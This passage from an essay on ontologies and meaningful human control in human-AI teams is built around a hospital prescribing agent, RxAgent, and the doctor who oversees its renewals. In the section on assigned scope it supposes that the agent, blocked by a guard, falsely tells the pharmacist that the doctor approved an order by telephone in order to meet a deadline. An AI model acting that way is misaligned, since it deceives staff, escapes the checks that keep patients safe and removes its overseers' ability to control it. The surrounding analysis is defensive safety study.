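prohibited(turn_left)  ->  tl_permitted = false
```

A different vehicle might have no such variable and instead choose its route from a map that scores how desirable each place is. Its anchor gives low scores to the places on the vehicle's left and has to update the scores whenever the vehicle turns, because different places are then on its left. The two anchors translate the same message but may not have the same effect. The variable rules out every left turn, whereas a vehicle that only compares scores may still turn left if everything else scores even lower. Somebody who reads only the work agreement would not know that one vehicle has a ban and the other a strong preference.

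The meaning of a message can also be defined incorrectly. An "inform" message is supposed to give the receiver information, but the rule as printed obliges the receiver to send information back, which fits "query" instead. A program could parse every "inform" message correctly and still create the wrong obligation.

Neural networks are harder to anchor because they spread each concept over many elements, and van Diggelen and colleagues leave open how to connect the language to them. For an agent built on a language model, the ward can avoid part of the problem by anchoring the agent's actions instead of its internal workings. RxAgent must send the ordering system a structured request with a patient, a drug and a dose. The guard can read that request and block it, whereas an instruction in the agent's prompt may not affect what the agent does.

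The demonstration used a swarm of simulated drones watching the area around a military base. When a drone detects something, an anchor turns the event into a message, and one module rates its relevance, ranking a possibly hostile contact above a friendly civilian. Another module estimates how busy the base commander is and what the commander already knows. A third then decides whether to pass the message on, and whether to use text or speech. The screens stay almost empty as long as nothing is wrong.

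Van Diggelen and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, which shows that the parts can run together, but they report no measurements of the commander's workload, speed or mistakes. The design depends heavily on the drones' classifications, since the commander may never hear about a hostile contact that a drone has recorded as a civilian. The same problem arises with renewals in Haas.

### Onto4MAT and human-swarm teams

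A person who directs a robot swarm usually thinks about the group, while each robot has data only about itself and its neighbours. In *Onto4MAT*, Hepworth, Baxter and Abbass (2022) propose an ontology to give both sides a shared description of their world. Earlier systems for such teams relied mostly on rules triggered by the type of interaction. Hepworth and colleagues argue that people can join effectively only if both sides can represent what they understand and communicate it to each other. They illustrate their general ontology with swarm shepherding, in which one or a few agents steer many others, as a dog steers sheep. The paper's abstract describes the ontology as offering building blocks for communication and shared understanding, but mentions no experiment with human operators.

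Shepherding shows how sensor data become symbols. Suppose a person asks whether a flock of robots is together. No sensor measures this directly, so a program has to calculate it, for instance by calling the flock scattered if any robot is more than 20 metres from the centre. If the farthest robot moves from 19 to 21 metres, that small change switches the symbol from "together" to "scattered" and can change the result of any rule that depends on it. If the knowledge base stores the distance as well as the symbol, a person can see how close the decision was.

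Factories need a similar translation. *Deploying OWL ontologies* is about people and robots assembling products together. It criticises most of the recent research for assuming fixed roles and leaving out communication during the work that could change who does what. If roles can change partway through a job, the translation has to be updated when they do.

### From a note to a fact

Text is harder than distances. Suppose that a nurse types "Pt doesn't want her water tablet any more". To turn this into a refusal that a rule can use, a program has to:

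1. find the parts that matter, here a patient, a drug and a refusal;
2. link each one to an identifier, so that "her water tablet" becomes the particular diuretic on her chart;
3. choose a class and relations from the ontology, such as `Refusal`, `byPatient` and `ofDrug`;
4. store the result with the time, the original sentence and the program that read it.

A language model can do all of this, and a SHACL shape can then reject any refusal recorded without a drug. The shape cannot detect when the model has picked the wrong diuretic, because the triples are still well formed.

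Researchers usually measure such systems by comparing their output with facts that people have extracted from the same text. If 100 notes contain 200 relevant facts and a model returns 180, of which 170 are correct, its precision is 170/180, or 94%, and its recall is 170/200, or 85%. Both figures count every fact equally, but missing 30 facts about patients' preferred mealtimes would do little harm, while missing one allergy could kill someone. A hospital should therefore ask for separate figures for allergies, refusals and doses. The comparison of prompts in the software company that used CCAI cannot provide these figures, because it tested the easier direction, in which facts went from the ontology to the model.

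Van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Ontology-Based Reflective Communication for Shared Human-AI Recognition of Emergent Collaboration Patterns*, avoided translating ordinary language into symbols by having people enter the symbols directly. Their ontology describes collaboration patterns, the ways of working together that a person and an agent develop on the job. In one pattern, a person clears small rocks from a pile that has buried an earthquake victim, then waits while a robot clears the large ones. To describe a pattern, the user drags ready-made blocks into two boxes, one for the situation and one for what the team does. They preferred blocks to ordinary language because blocks limit users to concepts in the ontology.

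Ten students who had almost finished master's degrees in AI tried the interface. They watched 14 short clips of a person and a virtual robot at work and described the patterns they saw. Their descriptions made sense and at least partly matched the researchers' own, but they had some consistent gaps. The students often recorded the robot's waiting for the person but not the person's waiting. Some described the two partners separately, which left out the coordination between them. Several had trouble expressing that the person was directing the robot. They also wanted to state what triggered an action and what followed from it, but the ontology had no terms for that.

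This kind of test takes little effort and can reveal more than a consistency check, because it shows which facts people will fail to enter. A nurse who can select only "accepted" or "refused" from a menu may choose "refused" for a patient who wanted to talk to a doctor first.

### Correct rules and a wrong label

Methotrexate is a drug for arthritis that patients take once a week, and taking it every day can be fatal. Suppose that a patient on the ward has a current order, number 36, for 10 mg weekly. A visiting doctor means to continue the treatment but writes "Continue methotrexate 10 mg daily". RxAgent's language model reads the note, gives weight to the word "continue", and records:

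```
order41   is a         RoutineRenewal
order41   renews       order36
order41   forPatient   patient12
order41   ofDrug       methotrexate
order41   hasDose      "10 mg"
```

A routine renewal keeps the same drug at the same dose, so order 41 isn't one. It would give the patient 70 mg a week instead of 10. The ward's rules are correct, but they take the label as given:

| Check | Labelled as a routine renewal | Labelled as a new order |
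|---|---|---|
| May RxAgent issue it alone? | Yes, the patient is stable | No |
| Does it need a doctor's approval? | No | Yes |
| Does the dose match order 36? | Yes, both are 10 mg | The check does not apply |
| Result | The order goes to the pharmacy | The order goes to Haas |

The dose check does not catch the mistake because the model left out the frequency. A reasoner finds no contradiction, and the provenance record shows that RxAgent acted within its permissions. Lund may still notice the mistake before dispensing, but the doctor's review has not happened.

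In a safer design, the model only extracts the drug, the amount and the frequency, and a separate program chooses the label by comparing all three with the earlier order. If any of them differs or is missing, the program treats the order as new. The model could still misread "daily" as "weekly", so the hospital also needs to know how often the model makes such mistakes.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this. Suppose that pharmacists check 1,000 requests to repeat an order, of which 50 contain a change, and that the system sorts 98% of each group correctly:

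| Request | Sorted as routine | Sorted as new |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (950) | 931 | 19 |
| Changed (50) | 1 | 49 |

The 19 unchanged orders in the last column take up some of Haas's time. The single changed order in the middle column is dangerous because she never sees it. A program that sorted every request as routine would be 95% accurate, but all 50 changed orders would go out without her approval. The hospital therefore needs to measure the error rate for changed orders alone, on a large enough sample. Even if the system made no mistakes on 50 changed orders, its true error rate for such orders could plausibly be almost 6%.

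### Tests with people

The evidence for the ontologies and related systems described so far is of three kinds:

| Kind of evidence | Examples | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | The flood scenario for IEEE 7007; Cranefield and Oren's earthquake; the simulated drones of van Diggelen and colleagues | The description fits a case that its developers chose |
| Technical test | The checks on gUFO by Almeida and colleagues; the queries in PROV-AGENT; the comparison of prompts in CCAI | The ontology or software does what its developers intended |
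| Experiment with people | The students who described clips for van Zoelen and colleagues; the comparison of teams below | People can use the ontology, or teams do better with it |

Most of the work falls into the first two rows, but one study, van Zoelen's doctoral thesis *Human-Machine Co-Learning* (2025), compares the results of teams with and without an ontology. Some teams were given the ontology of collaboration patterns and an interface for entering them. A person could record a useful pattern, and the machine could then repeat it in suitable situations. Teams with these tools improved more over time than teams without them, but the advantage did not last in more complex situations. Participants with the tools also rated the collaboration much more highly.

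They also used the tools to direct the machine. Van Zoelen considers this a drawback, because the two partners then stopped adapting to each other the way partners in the other teams did. A hospital might welcome it, since it wants Haas in charge, but a doctor who scripts everything the agent does would gain less from what the agent can notice by itself.

The thesis suggests that the ontology's contribution is modest. In two earlier experiments, machines that learned by trial and error adapted to their human partners without any formal model of them. Both partners developed patterns of behavior, but teams often failed to stick to a good one, possibly because the partners could not communicate about it. The ontology added a way to record a pattern and pass it on.

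*Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2025) tested activities designed to help people learn about a robot partner while the two searched for earthquake victims and evacuated them in a simulation. Participants given these activities knew more and understood the robot better than those without them, but their teams did not perform better. The experiment did not test an ontology, but it gives reason not to assume that a shared description of roles and abilities will improve results just because it improves understanding.

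Van Zoelen's ontology covers patterns of joint action, so her comparison doesn't show whether encoding permissions, trust or accountability would help a team like the ward's. She also tested the ontology and the interface together, so people may have benefited simply from stopping to write down what worked, which they could have done in a notebook. To separate the effects, the hospital could compare three groups of teams: one with its present procedures, one that also keeps free-text notes about who does what, and one that enters the same information through the ontology. It should count wrong doses that reach patients and the minutes staff spend on data entry, because an ontology that prevents few errors may not be worth an extra hour of typing on every shift.

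## What formal descriptions cannot settle about ethics and safety

A trial with three groups of teams could show the hospital whether its ontology prevents wrong doses. Suppose the ontology does prevent them, and that every axiom is correct, every record is complete and every query finishes in time. The hospital would still have to decide what should count as a routine order, find out whether Haas could really have stopped a renewal, and judge whether the ward as a whole is safe.

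### Vague and disputed terms

H. L. A. Hart argued that general rules have an "open texture", meaning that they leave some cases undecided. His example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric toy car. Better drafting cannot remove the problem, he argued, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not fully decided what they want. For example, they do not have to choose between quiet for the visitors and fun for the children until somebody brings a toy car to the park.

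After the methotrexate mistake, the ward might define a routine renewal as an order for the same drug, amount and frequency. Suppose a child taking 5 mg a day has grown from 20 to 25 kg. The next order fits the definition, but the dose has fallen from 0.25 to 0.20 mg per kilogram. A pharmacist may hesitate over this order and ask about it, whereas a query returns it as routine without any sign of doubt. The author can add a condition about weight, but the next doubtful case may be a syrup that replaces a tablet. Unlike a known exception, which an author can write as a separate rule, these cases force the hospital to decide whether it meant to save Haas from orders in which nothing has changed on paper or those in which nothing has changed that matters to the patient.

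"Appropriate oversight" is harder, because people disagree about its central cases as well as its borderline ones. The military debate about a similar term, "meaningful human control", shows how widely they can disagree. Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, cite advisers to the Dutch government who found no agreed international definition beyond the idea that human judgment should always be preserved. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes dropping the term. It takes control to mean direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, which conflicts with autonomy in both machines and human subordinates. Other writers think a system can be under meaningful control while no operator is watching it, if it responds to the right reasons and somebody suitable answers for it. If RxAgent issues a renewal at 3 a.m.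 and no doctor sees it until 8 a.m., the renewal lacks oversight if an operator must oversee the system directly, but may have it on the other writers' view.

An ontology can hold both readings and record who chose between them:

```
reading3   ofTerm      appropriateOversight
reading3   requires    doctorCanStopEachRenewal
reading4   ofTerm      appropriateOversight
reading4   requires    agentFollowsMedicalReasons
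choice2    selects     reading3
choice2    rejects     reading4
choice2    appliesTo   highRiskDrugs
choice2    madeBy      safetyCommittee
choice2    madeOn      2026-10-01
```

This is a good reply to the objection that formal rules hide value judgments. Anyone can see from the formal rules what the committee decided and for which drugs, whereas a prose policy of "appropriate oversight" lets the committee avoid the choice. If each rule also links to the reading of the term it depends on, a query can list the rules that need revision when the committee changes that reading. People who disagree about the term can still work together under a reading that some of them would not have chosen.

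The record doesn't show that the committee chose well, though. The readings are open-textured too, since "can stop each renewal" leaves open whether ten seconds is long enough. The ward can reduce the damage by letting the software answer "unclear" and call a person, for instance when the chart has changed in a way the definition doesn't mention. But charts change constantly, so somebody has to decide which changes justify a call.

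### Authority on paper

The committee chose an interpretation that requires a doctor to be able to stop each renewal of a high-risk drug. The ward can give Haas this permission by adding one triple, but she also needs the time and information to use it, which the triple does not provide.

Without them, Haas is in the moral crumple zone that Tomašev and colleagues warned about. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term by analogy with a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by taking the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

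One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light in the control room appeared to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the early blame still fell on the operators. A knowledge base can mislead people in the same way. A triple stating that RxAgent notified Haas at 03:10 may record only that the software sent a message.

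Her other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They had full authority to fly it, but they had little practice flying by hand at high altitude because they had spent long flights on autopilot. Haas may similarly lose the ability to spot a bad renewal if the agent handles nearly all of them for a year.

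People in this position may not protest. In the simulator experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), drivers shared the steering with an automated system that sometimes failed without warning. The researchers told them beforehand that they had to intervene. The drivers rated their sense of responsibility fairly high under both ways of sharing control, even though features of the system may have made it harder for them to act on that responsibility. Haas's signature on a form accepting responsibility for night renewals would therefore be weak evidence that the arrangement is fair to her.

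### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in 2018 that separate real control from a name on a form. *Meaningful human control* (2021) states them roughly as follows:

- Tracking: the system made up of people and AI responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs the system or interacts with it has a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour, capabilities and possible effects.

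A well-designed system could meet both conditions without an operator watching it or pressing a button for each action. A doctor who approves every order without understanding the agent does not satisfy the tracing condition.

Much depends on whose reasons count, and which ones. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, describes a scale of reasons that runs from intentions, the closest to a system's behaviour, through plans and norms to values, the most distant. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that a system can track the close reasons perfectly and fail to track the distant ones. If Haas asks for all renewals by eight, RxAgent can meet the deadline every day and still renew a sedative that is making a patient fall. It has then followed her intention but not the value behind it, the patient's health.

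The same paper discusses an argument that the relevant reasons are the ones people ought to act on, which may differ from the ones that move them. Suppose Haas wants the queue empty before lunch. An agent that approves doubtful orders to please her responds to her reasons, but nobody would call that meaningful control. As Verhagen reports it, the argument then holds that a fact that is a reason for one person is a reason for everyone, so tracking cannot show who is responsible and tracing alone must do so. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* replies that the distant reasons in a delegation belong to a particular role. The patient's health is a reason for everybody on the ward, but whoever delegated the night renewals is responsible for making sure they serve it.

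The ward can record both kinds of reasons as goals attached to each delegation. But tracking concerns what the agent would have done if the reasons had been different, and a log contains only what it did. To test tracking, the hospital could give RxAgent 50 pairs of charts that differ only in that one chart includes a new fall, and count how often the agent treats the two differently.

### Attempts to measure control

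George and colleagues studied whether a driver's behaviour shows how much control the driver feels. They put 24 people, mostly students and researchers, in a simulator with a virtual reality headset. Each person drove one trial by hand and eight with automated steering, overtaking slower traffic at a fixed 50 km/h. In each automated trial, the system failed to detect a motorcyclist and would have hit him if the driver had not steered away.

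In half of the automated trials, the driver and the system both applied force to the steering wheel throughout (haptic shared control). In the other half, the driver took over completely by applying enough force, and the system resumed after the driver let go (traded control). After every automated trial, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle".

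The researchers predicted 15 links between these ratings and measurements such as reaction time, but confirmed only one. The more the driver and the system pushed against each other, the less the driver felt understood by the vehicle, although the vehicle was following a prerecorded path and had no understanding of any driver. Another result was significant in the opposite direction from the prediction, with drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reporting more control. With so few drivers, the study could easily have missed weaker links. It still gives the ward a good reason not to treat an answer such as "I feel in control" as proof that Haas is in control. George and colleagues also distinguish between feeling in control and being in control.

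Drivers did better on several measures of behaviour under shared control than under traded control, reacting sooner, intervening more often and using less force. A similar design might help on the ward, since a doctor who makes small corrections throughout a shift may be readier to act than one who waits for a rare alarm.

Verhagen studied the tracing condition in teams of firefighters and robots. He first held a focus group with five experts on meaningful human control and then adapted an existing method that scores traceability in four steps. Each step can keep the previous score or lower it, but not raise it. His example compares an operator who has too much to do with one who lacks experience:

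| Step | What evaluators score | Overloaded operator | Inexperienced operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operational control by the human; by the robot | 3; 2 | 3; 2 |
| 2 | The human's involvement | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | The human's understanding of the robot; ability to interact with it | 4; 0 | 2; 2 |
| 4 | The human's understanding of their moral responsibility | 4 | 2 |
| | Final traceability | 0 | 2 |

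Step 1 takes the higher of its two scores, and each later step takes the lowest score so far. The overloaded operator understands the robot and her responsibility very well but cannot intervene, so her final score is 0. The inexperienced operator scores higher, although he has more weaknesses and they are probably harder to fix. Verhagen therefore recommends keeping all the scores, and the experts opposed setting a minimum score for sufficient control. A triple such as `rxAgent underMeaningfulControl true` would discard the information the hospital needs to make improvements.

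The experts also warned against inferring control from results, since a person in full control can still make a mistake and a system that nobody controls can do well by luck. They considered the hit rate useful as indirect evidence. When the robot wrongly keeps morally sensitive decisions for itself, the hit rate is the proportion of those cases in which the human steps in. If RxAgent wrongly keeps 20 such decisions and Haas takes back 5, her hit rate is 25%. Interviews are then needed to find out why she missed the other 15, because too many messages would call for a different remedy than too little training.

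In a later experiment, 72 people each worked with two simulated firefighting robots. The robots predicted how morally sensitive a decision was on a scale from 0 to 6 and passed it to the human above a threshold, which was 3.5 for the less autonomous robot and 5.0 for the other. For the decision whether to send in a firefighter to rescue a victim, the prediction was:

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.050 × minutes until the building may collapse − 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety threshold − 0.48 if the victim is close to the fire

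With 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a victim far from the fire, the result is 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47. The less autonomous robot hands this decision over, while the more autonomous one makes it itself. Participants could always overrule either robot.

Measured human control and moral trust were both higher with the less autonomous robot. This is partly expected, because that robot leaves more decisions to the human. The effect of explanations is more informative. The robots gave some participants no extra explanation, showed others how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, and showed a third group the possible consequences of each option. People in the third group disagreed with the robots more and took back more decisions, especially in the more sensitive situations. RxAgent could likewise tell Haas what may happen if it issues an order and if it waits.

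The formula came from a survey in which 54 people rated invented situations. "Morally sensitive" therefore means roughly what these people thought on average, and the formula reduces an open-ended term to a set of coefficients. The hit rate depends on the same judgment, because counting wrongly kept decisions requires first deciding which decisions were sensitive.

### What the ward can state and what it has to observe

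*Meaningful human control* derives four more practical properties from tracking and tracing, which George and colleagues used for their questionnaire. Each has a part that an ontology can hold and a part that somebody has to observe:

| Property | What the ward can state | What somebody has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| The system has explicit limits, including moral ones, and means of staying within them | Which orders RxAgent may handle, and for which patients | Whether it stays within the limits under pressure |
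| People and AI have compatible pictures of each other and the situation | A common vocabulary and each member's role | What Haas believes the agent is doing |
| People have the ability and authority to control the system | Haas's authority to stop a renewal | Whether she notices in time and whether stopping works |
| Each action links to at least one person aware of their responsibility | The link from the renewal to Haas | Whether she knows about it and understands it |

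Some of these observations are easy to make. Verhagen suggests a technique from aviation research in which the experimenter pauses a simulation at random moments and asks the operator what is happening. The hospital could stop a training session and ask Haas which orders RxAgent has issued in the last half hour.

The best defense of the ontology is that the ward can store such observations and make permissions depend on them. A SHACL shape could reject an assignment to the approver role unless the doctor has passed a test with planted errors in the past six months, and a query could flag any shift with more orders than one person can read. A rule that nobody reviews more than 20 orders an hour also protects Haas, because she can point to the breach when somebody blames her. This defense is strong because many crumple zones persist for lack of a record showing how little time the operator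 had.

A test still covers only the conditions under which it took place, and Haas may be more alert in a training room than at four in the morning. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on teams of people and robot swarms, argues that control depends on what operators can see, how the display shows uncertainty, whether they can contest and override the system, and how their organisation judges their decisions. If managers criticise Haas every time she delays an order, she may stop delaying them, even though her permission to do so will remain in the knowledge base. The report leaves open how to tell meaningful control from control that exists only as a procedure.

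Control also extends beyond the shift. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, 2023) treats it as something that arises over time from several people, machines and their context. People make some moral decisions before the moment of action and others during it. Van Diggelen notes that a ban on chemical weapons can rely on inspectors who detect a substance, but inspectors cannot tell whether humans have control by examining the technology alone. The ontology is most useful for the earlier decisions, such as setting a maximum dose, because the people who make them have time to write them down.

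### What categories do to the people described

To get the observations it needs, the ward has to monitor Haas. A record of how quickly she answers and how many errors she misses can protect her or help somebody discipline her.

Researchers argued about this long before AI agents joined teams. In the 1980s Terry Winograd, a computer scientist, and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister, developed The Coordinator, an email program. It prompted senders to label a message as a request, an offer or another kind of act, and tracked who had promised what by when. The design drew on speech act theory, the study of what people do by saying things. Chopra and Singh's commitments and the field in SAIL's messages that specifies the sender's purpose belong to the same tradition.

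The anthropologist Lucy Suchman criticised the program in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1994). She argued that a system which makes people encode their intentions in explicit categories carries an agenda of discipline and control. When a colleague says "I'll have a look at it", the two speakers work out together what that means, often later. When the program makes the sender choose a label, the label fixes the meaning, and managers who took no part in the conversation can inspect it. The people who choose the categories usually do not have to describe their own work in them.

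Winograd answered in the same journal that large organisations cannot coordinate without explicit, shared structures. People in a small group can rely on knowing each other, but people who work across departments and rarely meet need some regular way to tell who has agreed to what. He accepted that designers can impose categories badly, but thought they should base them on the experience of those who live with them rather than give up explicit categories.

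On the ward, Winograd is right about the approval of a dose. Lund must know whether "looks fine" from Haas was an approval, because a patient could die from the ambiguity. Suchman's criticism applies better to the rest of the day. If RxAgent turns "I'll have a look at it" in the ward's messages into a commitment with a deadline, the records will show that a nurse broke a promise she did not make. The ward could limit formal commitments to the few acts that need them and let people mark a matter as "still under discussion".

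The records also tend to cover some people more closely than others. The ward's knowledge base records Haas's decisions to the minute but contains nothing about the managers' promise to hire a second night doctor. The hospital can enter that promise as a commitment in the same format, with the managers as debtors. Whether it does depends on power in the organisation, and a reasoner will accept the knowledge base with or without the promise.

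Patients have even less say in how a system describes them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* notes that how a swarm senses, combines and displays data determines who appears as a person in need, a responder or a threat, and calls for these choices to be explicit and open to challenge. People can read an ontology's classes and object to them, which is much harder with the internal categories of a neural network. But a patient can do this only if somebody shows her the class and has the authority to change it.

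Fairness raises the same difficulty. Suppose that the hospital wants RxAgent to treat patients who need an interpreter fairly:

| | Renewals | With a problem | Sent to Haas by a perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who need an interpreter | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Other patients | 100 | 5 | 5 |

The agent misses no problems in either group, so it is fair by a measure that compares missed problems. But it is unfair by a measure that compares how often patients have to wait for a doctor, which is 20% in one group and 5% in the other. Once the hospital picks a measure, a query can calculate it, but only if the record includes who needs an interpreter. Patients may have good reasons not to want that label in their charts. If the hospital leaves it out, no query can reveal an unfair pattern.

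### Hazards that nobody listed

Safety engineers distinguish the reliability of a part from the safety of the whole. Nancy Leveson, who has argued for this distinction for decades, illustrates it with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The spacecraft probably crashed because its software mistook a jolt from the unfolding legs for contact with the ground and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as expected, and the accident came from an interaction between them that the designers had not fully accounted for.

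The ward could produce such an accident with three sensible rules:

1. RxAgent may renew a drug if the patient's latest kidney result is normal.
2. To spare patients needless blood tests, LabAgent schedules a kidney test only when a doctor changes an order.
3. RxAgent sends Haas only the orders that are no longer routine.

A patient with a normal result in January gets his renewals. Because they are routine, Haas does not see them and changes nothing. LabAgent therefore schedules no test, and the January result remains the latest. By October his kidneys may be failing. Yet every agent has stayed within its permissions, every duty has a holder, the log is complete, and the rules are consistent, so a reasoner finds no contradiction.

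Ahmed and colleagues collect evidence that a safeguard against one risk can make another worse. For example, detailed explanations are supposed to help doctors judge an AI system's advice, but they can overload busy doctors, who then rely on the advice even more. The two researchers' proposals of more explanations and fewer interruptions are each reasonable alone, but they may conflict on a crowded ward. Heijnen and colleagues add causes that no rule about the agent would cover, such as people who neglect a task after losing track of the overall situation, or an opponent who learns to exploit a system's predictable behaviour.

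Leveson's method for finding such hazards, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from the actions by which one part of a system controls another. For each action, analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| The action | Example for RxAgent's renewals |
|---|---|
| does not happen when it should | Insulin runs out because nobody renews it |
| happens when it should not | The agent renews a drug that the kidneys can no longer clear |
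| happens too early, too late or in the wrong order | The renewal goes out before the result arrives |
| stops too soon or continues too long | A two-week course of steroids continues for months |

The analysts then ask what information the controller needs and how it could be missing or wrong. Explicit scopes make this much easier, because the ward's knowledge base already lists agents, actions, conditions and duties. A query could find every fact that a permission depends on but that nobody has an unconditional duty to keep up to date. It would return the kidney result, and the ward could break the loop by requiring a test every three months.

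The query works because the ward has recorded all three rules, but it cannot find a hazard that involves something outside the knowledge base. Suppose a patient is on certain blood pressure drugs, and his daughter brings him a salt substitute made of potassium chloride. The combination can raise his potassium to a dangerous level. An experienced nurse might notice the jar on the table, but the knowledge base has no triple for it. Analysts can add food to the model afterwards, but the next hazard may involve something else they left out.

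### An assigned scope and actual conduct

A scope in a knowledge base describes what an agent may do, but writing it down does not make the agent keep to it, because the agent's behaviour comes from its program and training.

A guard between RxAgent and the ordering system can turn part of the scope into a barrier, but only on that route. If the agent can also send messages, it could write to Lund that Haas has approved an order by telephone, and Lund might dispense the drug without an entry in the ordering system. A goal such as "get renewals out by eight" may be enough to make the agent try another route when one is blocked, even without any bad intention. The hospital can close the routes it knows about, for instance by requiring Lund to accept approvals only from the ordering system, but a more capable agent may find routes that nobody thought of.

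Explicit scopes are still worth having, because nobody can say that an agent has exceeded a scope that was never stated. In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) recommend a one-page charter for each agent, listing its purpose, data sources, allowed and forbidden actions, human owner and shutdown procedure. They also want each agent to have its own identity rather than use a shared account or a person's login. They cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish the actions of people from those of AI agents. Theirs is a position paper without a field study, but the case for separate identities needs little proof. If RxAgent used Haas's login, its breaches would look like her decisions. She would then be in a crumple zone, and even a perfect ontology could not reveal it.

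Detecting a breach helps little if nobody can undo its effects, so the hospital should allow the widest scopes where it can reverse the agent's actions. Elsewhere it should keep a person or a physical barrier, such as a locked cabinet, in the agent's way.

### Stating, checking and guaranteeing

Formal methods can handle some requirements for a team like the ward's more fully than others. In the table, "state" means to write the requirement so that a program can apply it, "check" means to find out whether the team has met it so far, and "guarantee" means to ensure that the team will keep meeting it.

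| Requirement | State | Check | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an approver | Yes | Yes, with a shape that tests the record | Yes for the name, if software refuses orders without one; no for the approver's real authority |
| Logging | Yes | Partly, by comparing logs from separate systems | Only for events that pass through working logging software |
| Limits on action | Yes, once somebody has settled the terms | Yes, for actions that leave a trace under the agent's own identity | Only on routes that a reliable guard controls, and only if its data are right |
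| Fairness | Only after somebody has chosen a measure and the groups to compare | Yes, if the record includes the groups and enough outcomes | No, because patients, staff and software change |
| Adequate supervision | Partly: time, information, training and authority | Only by observing people, for example with planted errors and interviews | No |
| Absence of unforeseen harm | Only as a general aim | No; analysis can find some hazards, and an accident can show that others remained | No |
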